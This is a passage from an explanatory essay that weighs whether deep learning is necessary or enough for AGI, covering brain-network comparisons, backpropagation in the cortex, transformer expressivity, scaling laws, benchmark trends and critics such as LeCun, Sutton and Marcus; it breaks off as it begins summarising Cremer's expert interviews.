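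*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different measure. It estimates how strongly a network's features favour one category over another for each image, and tests whether these values correlate with the same estimates from a monkey's V4 and IT cells. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less closely. The two papers' results differ for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. One such network came closest to people in Linsley and colleagues' comparison of which parts of an image matter, but as a group these networks matched the monkeys' decisions less well than ordinary networks did.

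All these measures have limits. Neurons are noisy, so no model can predict them perfectly. In the recordings used in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the typical ceiling on the correlation was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other. A weighted sum of thousands of units can also fit many things. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on brain scans predicted higher visual areas about as well as networks trained on visual tasks. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) makes the test stricter by allowing only a few units per neuron, and finds that this generally separates trained networks more clearly from networks with random weights.

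The brain may not need a single hierarchy for vision. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained one network to predict activity in visual areas V1 through V4 together, and another with a separate branch for each area. The separate branches predicted brain activity accurately without learning the usual hierarchy. But each branch was itself a deep network, so this isn't evidence that one layer would be enough.

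The divergence matters more to the necessity argument than the original match does, because it shows that quite different sets of features can support accurate recognition. A future method might use yet another set. But both the brain and the networks process an image in several stages.

### Could the cortex use backpropagation?

If the cortex learned by backpropagation, the brain would be a deep learning system made of different material. Since Francis Crick raised the issue in 1989, the standard objection has been that neurons have no obvious way to carry out backpropagation. In the two-weight network from the first section, backpropagation multiplied the output's error of 2 by the second weight, 3, to get a slope of 6 for the hidden unit. To do the same, a real neuron would need the strength of a connection further along the chain, but signals travel along a nerve fibre in one direction.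 A separate set of fibres could carry the error back, but their connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and nobody knows what would keep them equal.

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights needn't equal the forward ones by sending the error back through fixed random weights. If the random weight in the example were 0.7, the hidden unit would receive 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 instead of 6, which is the wrong size but has the right sign. When a random weight has the wrong sign, the early feedback is misleading, but training tends to bring the forward weights into rough agreement with the random ones. The method worked on handwritten digits, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed that gap by letting the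 backward weights learn to copy the forward ones without direct access to them.

So the brain could do something like backpropagation, but that doesn't show that it does. Hinton, who helped to popularise the method, wrote in 2022 that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error slopes backwards or stores its activity for a later backward pass. Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the brain learns in a different order, in which neurons first settle into the activity they ought to have had and the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time.

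The best recent evidence concerns the results of learning. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, trained three monkeys to tell apart eight objects, such as an elephant and a chair, in 800 images with varied views and backgrounds. They then compared the monkeys' IT cells with those of three untrained monkeys:

| Measure | Increase in trained monkeys |
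|---|---|
| How selectively a typical recording site responded to particular objects | 63% |
| How closely views of the same object clustered together | 41% |
| How well a simple classifier could identify the object from IT | 23% |

Sörensen and colleagues then used gradient descent to train 660 deep networks with various settings on the same images. Of these, 208 ended up about as good at the task as the monkeys, and 59 of the 208 also matched the changes in IT on all three measures. Gradient descent therefore roughly predicts how the cortex changes. This doesn't show that the cortex computes gradients, because a different learning rule that also reduces errors could change the cells in similar ways. The measures do rule out some models, since most of the networks that performed like the monkeys failed at least one.

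The untrained monkeys' IT cells already contained enough information to tell the eight objects apart as well as the trained monkeys could. Training made the information easier to read, but the general-purpose features existed beforehand. Those features could have come from earlier visual experience or from the genes.

### Wiring that evolution supplied

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A foal stands within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Zador thinks AI researchers are wrong to compare their networks with babies, because a baby starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, training a network on a billion photographs is more like evolution than like a child's learning.

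Genes can't list every connection in the brain, however. Zador estimates that the human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and that specifying the target of each would take 37 bits. The full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds (three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits). Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and infers that genes must encode compact rules for wiring, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". In 2024, he and his colleagues compressed the description of a trained artificial network by several orders of magnitude, and the network they rebuilt from it could perform almost as well as the original before any further training.

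Animal studies suggest that vision is partly innate. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that respond to edges at particular angles in kittens that had never seen anything. High-level features may depend more on experience. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces and reported in 2017 that the monkeys did not develop the usual clusters of face-selective cells in the inferior temporal cortex. Both results are consistent with vision that starts with innate structure and then develops through learning.

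Zador's case is a problem for the premise that *only* learning in several levels finds high-level features. If evolution is not a kind of learning, it is a second way to find them, at least in animals that see well from birth. If evolution counts as learning, because it tries variations and keeps the ones that work, the premise can still be true, but it covers far more than anything resembling deep learning.

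### Borrowing someone else's network

The argument also doesn't account for an AGI that uses deep learning without being built on it. An AGI that reasons with logic and explicit programs might only be able to read text. To find the school buses in a photograph, it could download SAM 3 or train a small neural network of its own. It would then rely on deep learning to see, even though its intelligence didn't depend on it.

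Whether this AGI needs deep learning depends on what counts as part of it. Burnell and colleagues count built-in tools, so by their standard the AGI plus SAM 3 is a hybrid that contains deep learning. But people don't usually consider an astronomer's telescope part of her mind. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish having a skill from being able to acquire it. If an AGI must already be able to see, the reasoner became an AGI only when it acquired the network, and deep learning was a necessary part. If an AGI only has to be able to acquire skills, the reasoner was an AGI before it had the network.

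The objection therefore weakens the claim that an AGI must be a deep network, or must have one at its core, more than it weakens the narrower claim about the senses. If an AGI could choose any method and still downloaded a deep network, that would be strong evidence that deep learning is the most convenient way to see, but it would not show that deep learning is necessary.

### When everything counts as a successor

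The words "or a successor" rule out many counterexamples to the argument, and a loose enough definition of "successor" rules out all of them. If a successor is whatever replaces deep learning and works, the conclusion is only that an AGI will perceive with deep learning or with something else that works, which is trivially true.

In *Deep neural networks*, Smith (2016) widens the term until it includes human brains. He starts with ordinary networks of simple units, which he doubts can produce AGI, though he grants that they can be useful components. He then allows loops, signals sent as brief spikes, units as complicated as real neurons, and chemicals that spread out and affect every connection nearby. With brains now included, he concludes that deep neural networks are "the only show in town" for an animal-like AGI. Smith is open about widening the term, but his conclusion is not a prediction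 about the systems that developers train today, because an AGI built by copying the brain, using nothing that researchers learned from ImageNet, would also prove him right.

A useful definition has to allow for failure. If a successor must learn several levels of features from data, then any of these would refute the claim that perception needs deep learning or a successor:

- a vision program that a person or machine worked out from physics and general knowledge, without learning from images
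- a method with only one level of learned features that matched people on ordinary scenes
- a copy of an adult brain's wiring that could see as soon as someone switched it on

The last of these is perhaps the clearest case, because it copies the result of learning without doing any learning itself. Early attempts have still needed some training. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's visual system from a map of its connections. The map doesn't give the strength of each connection or the properties of each cell, so they set these by training the model with gradient descent to detect motion.

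### How strong is the case for necessity?

The answer depends on what "necessary" means and on whether successors to deep learning count. The table applies to an AGI that must see and hear.

| Claim | Deep learning only | Deep learning or a successor |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI could perceive without it | False | False |
| Every other route would cost too much | Unproven | Probably true |
| The first AGI will use it to perceive | Very likely | Almost certain |

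The strict claim fails because a finished perceptual system doesn't have to come from training. In theory, someone could type in its weights or copy a brain.

The claim about resources is harder to judge. The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to see in a few years, so an efficient alternative to present-day deep learning may already exist in nature. Engineers don't know how to build it, and no one can say how long they will take to find out. The case for necessity is much stronger if successors count, because nobody can list the features of ordinary scenes in advance, and learning in levels greatly reduced the number of examples needed on the random hierarchies. Evolution is the main exception, but repeating it from scratch might take far more computation than training a network.

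The forecast that an AGI will use deep learning or a successor for its senses is the easiest claim to defend. The strongest AI systems of 2026 already use deep networks to process images, and Meta has published the weights of its vision models DINOv3 and SAM 3. Even a team that built the rest of its AGI on different principles would have little reason to develop another method for vision.

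## What is the case that deep learning is enough for AGI?

A machine that sees and hears well might still be unable to plan a journey or prove a theorem. Some people think deep learning can provide those abilities too. Their case begins with mathematical results about what networks can compute and ends with trends they expect to continue.

### What transformers can compute

A transformer writes text one token at a time and uses the same number of layers for each token, however hard the question. This limits what it can work out in a single pass. For example, if someone reads out a long list of shuffles for five cups in a row, the task is to give the cups' final order. Researchers widely conjecture that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this immediately for lists of every length.

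The problem becomes easy if the transformer first writes down intermediate results, which researchers call a chain of thought:

```
start                     A B C D E
swap 1st and 2nd          B A C D E
move last to the front    E B A C D
swap 3rd and 5th          E B D C A
```

Each line depends only on the line above it and one instruction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the list.

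The same approach works for any computer program. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at each step. A transformer can record what changed at each step by writing a token. To read the tape, it uses attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to combine, to find what the machine last wrote at the current position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can therefore simulate any Turing machine.

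How much chain of thought adds to a transformer's power depends heavily on the number of steps. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), it adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is about 20 steps for a million tokens. If the number can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Transformers can also simulate other computers fairly efficiently. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) cites an earlier proof that some transformer can do whatever a Turing machine does in r steps, using a number of tokens proportional to r.

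Real transformers can handle far less text at once than the theory allows. For an input of 10,000 tokens, the square of the length is 100 million tokens, each requiring a pass through the whole network. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real transformer's limit.

### Why training might not find the right program

These proofs choose weights that implement a known program. They show that such weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. For example, a small network can compute parity, the product of many hidden inputs, but gradient-based training can't find that network efficiently.

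Training examples alone are not enough to determine the right function. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A thousand training examples fix the answers for at most a thousand of them and leave more than a million open, so the number of functions that fit the examples perfectly has over 300,000 digits. Training can only find the right one if something about the network or the training method favours it. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and the reuse of filters in a convolutional network is one example.

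Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known objections to LLMs by whether they concern what a model could represent, what it could compute in a reasonable time, or what it could learn from a feasible amount of data. Surprisingly many concern learning rather than capacity. For example, LeCun objects that LLMs lack world models. A large enough network could presumably represent a world model, so the question is whether it could learn one from text.

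Writing out intermediate steps can help a network learn as well as compute. In 2022, Noam Wies and colleagues proved that parity over many positions becomes learnable if someone supplies the running product after each position in the training examples. Each step is then a product of just two values, which gradient descent learns easily.

### From one moment of thought to many

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three inventors and later a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2014 that deep networks should be able to match people at perception. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so if a person recognises a face in a tenth of a second, her brain has time for no more than about ten steps in sequence. A big network with ten layers can also perform ten steps in sequence, so it should be able to do the same.

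Andrew Ng, who had worked with Coates on single-layer networks, gave managers a similar rule in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with "less than one second of thought", AI can probably automate it now or soon.

Sutskever's count treats each neuron as one unit in a network, which is too simple. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron accurately. Ten neurons in a row might therefore correspond to 50 to 80 layers. Many modern networks are that deep, but the argument still shows only that a suitable network might exist. Ng's rule also has exceptions. A person can name the circled letter in a word in about a second, yet in 2024 leading multimodal models often got it wrong.

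Most intellectual work takes longer than a second, but people do much of it as a series of short steps, using notes to keep track. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed language models a few worked solutions before asking a new question, so that the models wrote out their own steps. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%. Other researchers got improvements just by adding the instruction "let's think step by step". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* notes that even worked examples with mistakes could help, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than from what the models learn from the examples.

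Developers then found a way to train models to produce the steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful solutions more likely. No person wrote example solutions for this stage. During training, the model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

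R1-Zero learned useful steps on its own, which partly answers the question of who supplies them. But the method needs answers that a program can check, and the model has to succeed occasionally before training begins, because there is nothing to reward if every attempt at a problem fails.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a more general lesson from the history of AI in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but the programs stop improving. Meanwhile computers get cheaper, and a more general method that can use the extra computation overtakes them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He wrote that "we want AI agents that can discover like we can", and he recommended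 two general methods, search and learning.

The switch from SIFT to AlexNet fits this pattern well, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of networks and datasets. Sutton's essay is also weaker support for deep learning than people sometimes assume, because one of its main examples, the chess computer Deep Blue, won by search without a deep network. His lesson is about which research programmes tend to win, and it doesn't establish that any current one will reach AGI.

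Sutton himself has become a critic of LLMs. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action turned out well. He granted that they use enormous computation, but they also depend on a huge store of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Training with rewards for checkable answers meets part of his objection, since a model like R1-Zero learns from its own successes and failures, though only on problems that somebody has prepared.

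He doubts the standard methods of deep learning as well as LLMs. In 2024, he, Shibhansh Dohare and other colleagues reported that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on one new task after another. Continually resetting a few little-used units largely prevented this, so the remedy modified deep learning rather than replacing it.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws make the case for more computation quantitative. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of a language model falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more careful formula in 2022, after training over 400 models:

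L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

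Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, to DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
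| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on nearly five times as much data. The formula correctly implied that this was a better use of the computation. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored about 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%.

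The imaginary model would need about 100 times as much computation as Chinchilla, since the cost of training is proportional to parameters times tokens. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical p of 14.4%, and a loss of 1.81 to 16.3%. The most that any model could reach is 18.5%. (That ceiling is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and got E = 1.82, which would put it at about 16%.)

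A hundredfold increase is feasible. In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on it 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10, so it would grow a hundredfold in two years. Data could be harder to find. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, only about 20 times the imaginary model's data. Genewein and colleagues think models might get around this limit by training on data from their own activity.

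### Why a lower loss is not the same as more ability

The rise from 14.4% to 16.3% with 100 times the computation could include an important gain in ability, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with intelligence. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a model gives the right token a probability of 1%. Raising that to 99% would be an important gain, yet it would lower the average loss by less than 0.0005. A model could also lower its loss by much more than that just by learning more facts about celebrities.

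Small improvements can have large effects on long tasks too. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. So an ability may seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy per step has improved only a little, and the scaling formula doesn't show when this will happen.

No particular loss corresponds to human-level intelligence, either. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. Models therefore passed people on this measure years ago, when they could barely do arithmetic.

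Developers therefore have to measure abilities directly and extrapolate from the results. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. They think effective computation could keep growing until at least 2030, but that the current approach could also reach its natural limits by then.

### The record since 2025

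AI has improved most dramatically in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the institute Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

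The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the low early scores may therefore reflect faulty answers. OpenAI also paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems. But corrections can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and the tests aren't the only evidence. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that had no answer key, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a language that lets a computer check each step.

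Mathematics is a favourable case for deep learning because reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked. METR, a research organisation, tests models on a somewhat wider range of work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve shows it succeeding on half of tasks. If a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

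| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months since 2019. Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last figure is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long.

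The optimistic argument extrapolates the trend in time horizons. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a working month of about 170 hours in a little over a year. But this horizon is measured at 50% success, and the horizon for work reliable enough to delegate safely is much shorter. The tasks used to measure it also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which a month of real work often lacks.

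### Who thinks the present recipe is enough?

The plainest statement of the scaling claim came in 2022 from Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, who had built Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. They suggested that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) quote and dispute this claim in *Position*.

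In 2026, the strongest public optimism comes from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, though they talk mostly about dates, not method. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

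None of these remarks is a claim that scaling alone will be enough. Knowing how to build AGI might include knowing which new methods to try. Self-improvement makes it even harder to say whether deep learning is enough, because today's models might help researchers invent a quite different kind of system. Deep learning would then have led to AGI, even though the AGI might not be a deep network.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejects the scaling claim but not deep learning. At Davos he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. "Maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", he said. According to Kahn, the gaps Hassabis had in mind include learning continually and learning from few examples.

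Liao and colleagues object to scaling on different grounds. They argue that a single model trained on very different tasks has to compromise among them, so several specialised agents with a good way of dividing the work should need far fewer examples. Their calculation assumes that the single model can't exploit any structure in the data and that the agents divide the work almost perfectly. The first assumption is doubtful, since deep networks learned the random hierarchies efficiently by discovering their structure. The agents would also be deep networks themselves, so the argument opposes using one big model rather than deep learning in general.

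### A claimed proof of impossibility

A few critics argue that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that it would require modelling systems "of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model". If that is true of the brain, a transformer's ability to carry out any computation does not show that deep learning can produce AGI. But AGI only has to match what people can do, and a machine might manage that without an accurate model of the brain, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

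In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is computation and that a suitable program exists. They claim to prove that no one could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour in every kind of situation and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She only needs to find a program that picks humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance.

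The proof compares her task with an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples, each a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to decide which. Computer scientists already knew that no fast method can solve every such puzzle, given standard assumptions. The proof then goes as follows:

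1. Suppose that a fast learning method, M, could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle.
3. Run M on the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
5. M would then solve every puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so M can't exist.

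Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, rejects the third step. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, which an arbitrary puzzle need not resemble. The puzzle's labels might come from a secret code, for example. A method that learns conversation and chess but fails to crack the code would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem without solving the puzzle.

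The third step holds if M must be able to learn from any data, but the proof then shows only that no method can efficiently learn every function, which computer scientists have known for decades. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would imply that no one could train a network on ImageNet, or even teach one to tell bright images from dark ones. But photographs and human behaviour are both highly structured, and a method with a suitable inductive bias can exploit that structure.

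A defender might reply that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including those that make secret codes, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that data about such behaviour could include the intermediate steps people write down, which may make the algorithm much easier to learn, as the running products did for parity. If the data leaves out both these steps and the secret key, learning may well be impossible, but people can't guess the output of a secret code either.

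Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce a humanlike intelligence, then either the standard assumptions behind such proofs are wrong or our existence is an extremely unlikely accident. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the task is intractable in general. It is less reassuring for engineers, because evolution took billions of years and did not involve learning from recordings of human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machine learning can't produce AGI.

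## What do critics say deep learning lacks, and how have their claims fared?

The best-known critics of today's AI fall into two camps, though people often quote them as if they agreed. Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton doubt that LLMs, or the usual ways of training them, will lead to AGI, but they would mostly replace them with other trained networks. Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Ben Goertzel want something besides deep learning, such as explicit logic or a search through possible programs, usually working alongside a network. If LLMs stalled, all six could say they had expected it. If a new kind of deep network then succeeded on its own, that would support LeCun's view but not Marcus's.

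### Critics who want different deep learning

LeCun thinks text leaves out too much about the physical world and would rather train world models on video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that does so.

His most testable claim was soon proved wrong. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves too, but that no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Within about a year, chatbots trained only on text and code were correctly answering that the object moves with the table. This shows that people, including very good researchers, are bad at guessing what a network can extract from text, though it doesn't show that text contains everything a toddler knows about objects.

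Sutskever is more worried about how models learn. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He also compared two students, one who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100 hours. He said the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models are more like the first.

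Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People learn these quickly too, so he infers that they have a better learning method. He takes this as proof that such a method exists, but adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

Sutskever rejects the scaling claim but not deep learning itself. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he says the field has gone back to an "age of research", but he told Patel that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

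Sutton objects that LLMs imitate people and have no goals of their own. More specifically, he said in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it won't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models solving maths problems often switch approaches when one fails. This didn't persuade Sutton, who sees mathematics as a kind of computation and thinks facts about the world have to be learned by acting and observing the consequences. He would start with animals, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

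Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Percepts and concepts

In 2017, Sarah Constantin, a writer trained as a mathematician, argued that bigger networks would not be enough. She distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of similar data points, such as all the images that look roughly like a certain stick figure. A concept, such as "man", has to stay the same when the data changes. If a robot gets a new camera with four times as many pixels, every image changes format, but "man" should still mean the same thing.

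Concepts matter because general statements depend on them. "All men are mortal", unlike "Socrates is mortal", covers every man, including those nobody has met. A system can't give such a statement a probability without some idea of what counts as a man and how many there might be, and pixels don't provide one. Constantin pointed out that researchers didn't know how to assign these probabilities coherently even with Bayesian networks, which she regarded as more general than neural networks. She therefore doubted that neural networks would work it out unaided, and expected AGI to need a conceptual breakthrough.

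The argument is weakest where it assumes that if researchers don't know how to do something, a network won't learn to do it. Researchers had no formula for a face either, yet networks learned to recognize faces. Constantin's answer was that people did understand images in some ways. They knew that natural images are mostly smooth and that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, and they built this knowledge into convolutional networks. Nobody had a comparable understanding of concepts, so she predicted that learning would stop short where human understanding did. Researchers have since built networks that put this prediction to the test.

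In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found a unit in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These have almost nothing in common as pixels, so the unit is much closer to a concept than to a percept. But when the same team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person would read the label and still see an apple, but CLIP had linked the word to the object without distinguishing between them.

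Networks also handle "all" and "there exists" better than Constantin expected. Deep networks now write long proofs that pass the checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker rejects any proof that confuses "every number has a larger prime" with "some prime is larger than every number", so these proofs are strong evidence that networks can use predicate logic. They are weaker evidence that networks can form concepts from raw data, because people had already supplied the concepts in text and in Lean's library.

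### Symbols, programs and other architectures

Marcus has made the longest list of complaints. In his critical appraisal of 2018, he raised ten concerns about deep learning:

1. It needs too much data.
2. What it learns transfers poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, such as working out what a text implies.
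5. It is hard to inspect.
6. It doesn't combine well with existing knowledge.
7. It can't inherently tell causes from correlations.
8. It assumes that the world stays much the same.
9. People can't fully trust its answers.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee how it will behave.

He qualified most of these with "thus far", which limits them to the networks of 2018. That was fair to deep learning, but it makes the list hard to refute. Several items still hold. Researchers can explain only parts of what large networks compute, and chatbots still make confident false statements. The pneumonia networks that relied on signs of which hospital an image came from illustrate the seventh and eighth concerns.

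Marcus made a riskier prediction in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on five tasks that he thought AI would not manage by 2029. The tasks were to understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. He seems most likely to be wrong about the last one, because AI systems now write formal proofs of research results. No robot has come close to cooking competently in whatever kitchen it is put in.

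He proposes combining networks with symbols, which are explicit variables and rules. A rule such as "double x" applies to every number, while a network that has learned to double the numbers from 1 to 100 may give the wrong answer for 1,000.

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, agrees that neural networks are good at intuition and unreliable with exact rules. He proposes using a network to guide the search for a short program that explains the examples, and he co-founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue this.

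Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, is building an architecture called OpenCog Hyperon, in which logical reasoning, program learning and neural networks share a store of knowledge. He argued in 2015 that adversarial examples were a symptom of poor internal representations. He thought a network should describe a car with something like a grammar, as wheels and windows in certain relations, so that other components could reason about the description. Adversarial examples remain a problem, but the car unit in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, which suggests that ordinary training can produce some of this structure.

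Other AGI architectures give neural networks a smaller role or none. Pei Wang designed the reasoning system NARS, for example, to cope with too little knowledge and time. None of these architectures has come close to LLMs on the usual tests of language, programming or mathematics. They have had far less funding, so this doesn't prove the ideas wrong, but they also haven't shown the steady improvement that would attract more.

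### What twenty-five experts disagreed about

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, interviewed 25 researchers in 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning. They came from machine learning, other areas of computer science, neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and mathematics, and between them they named 40 limitations. Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments, so her results can't show how common each view was.

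Much of the disagreement came down to five questions:

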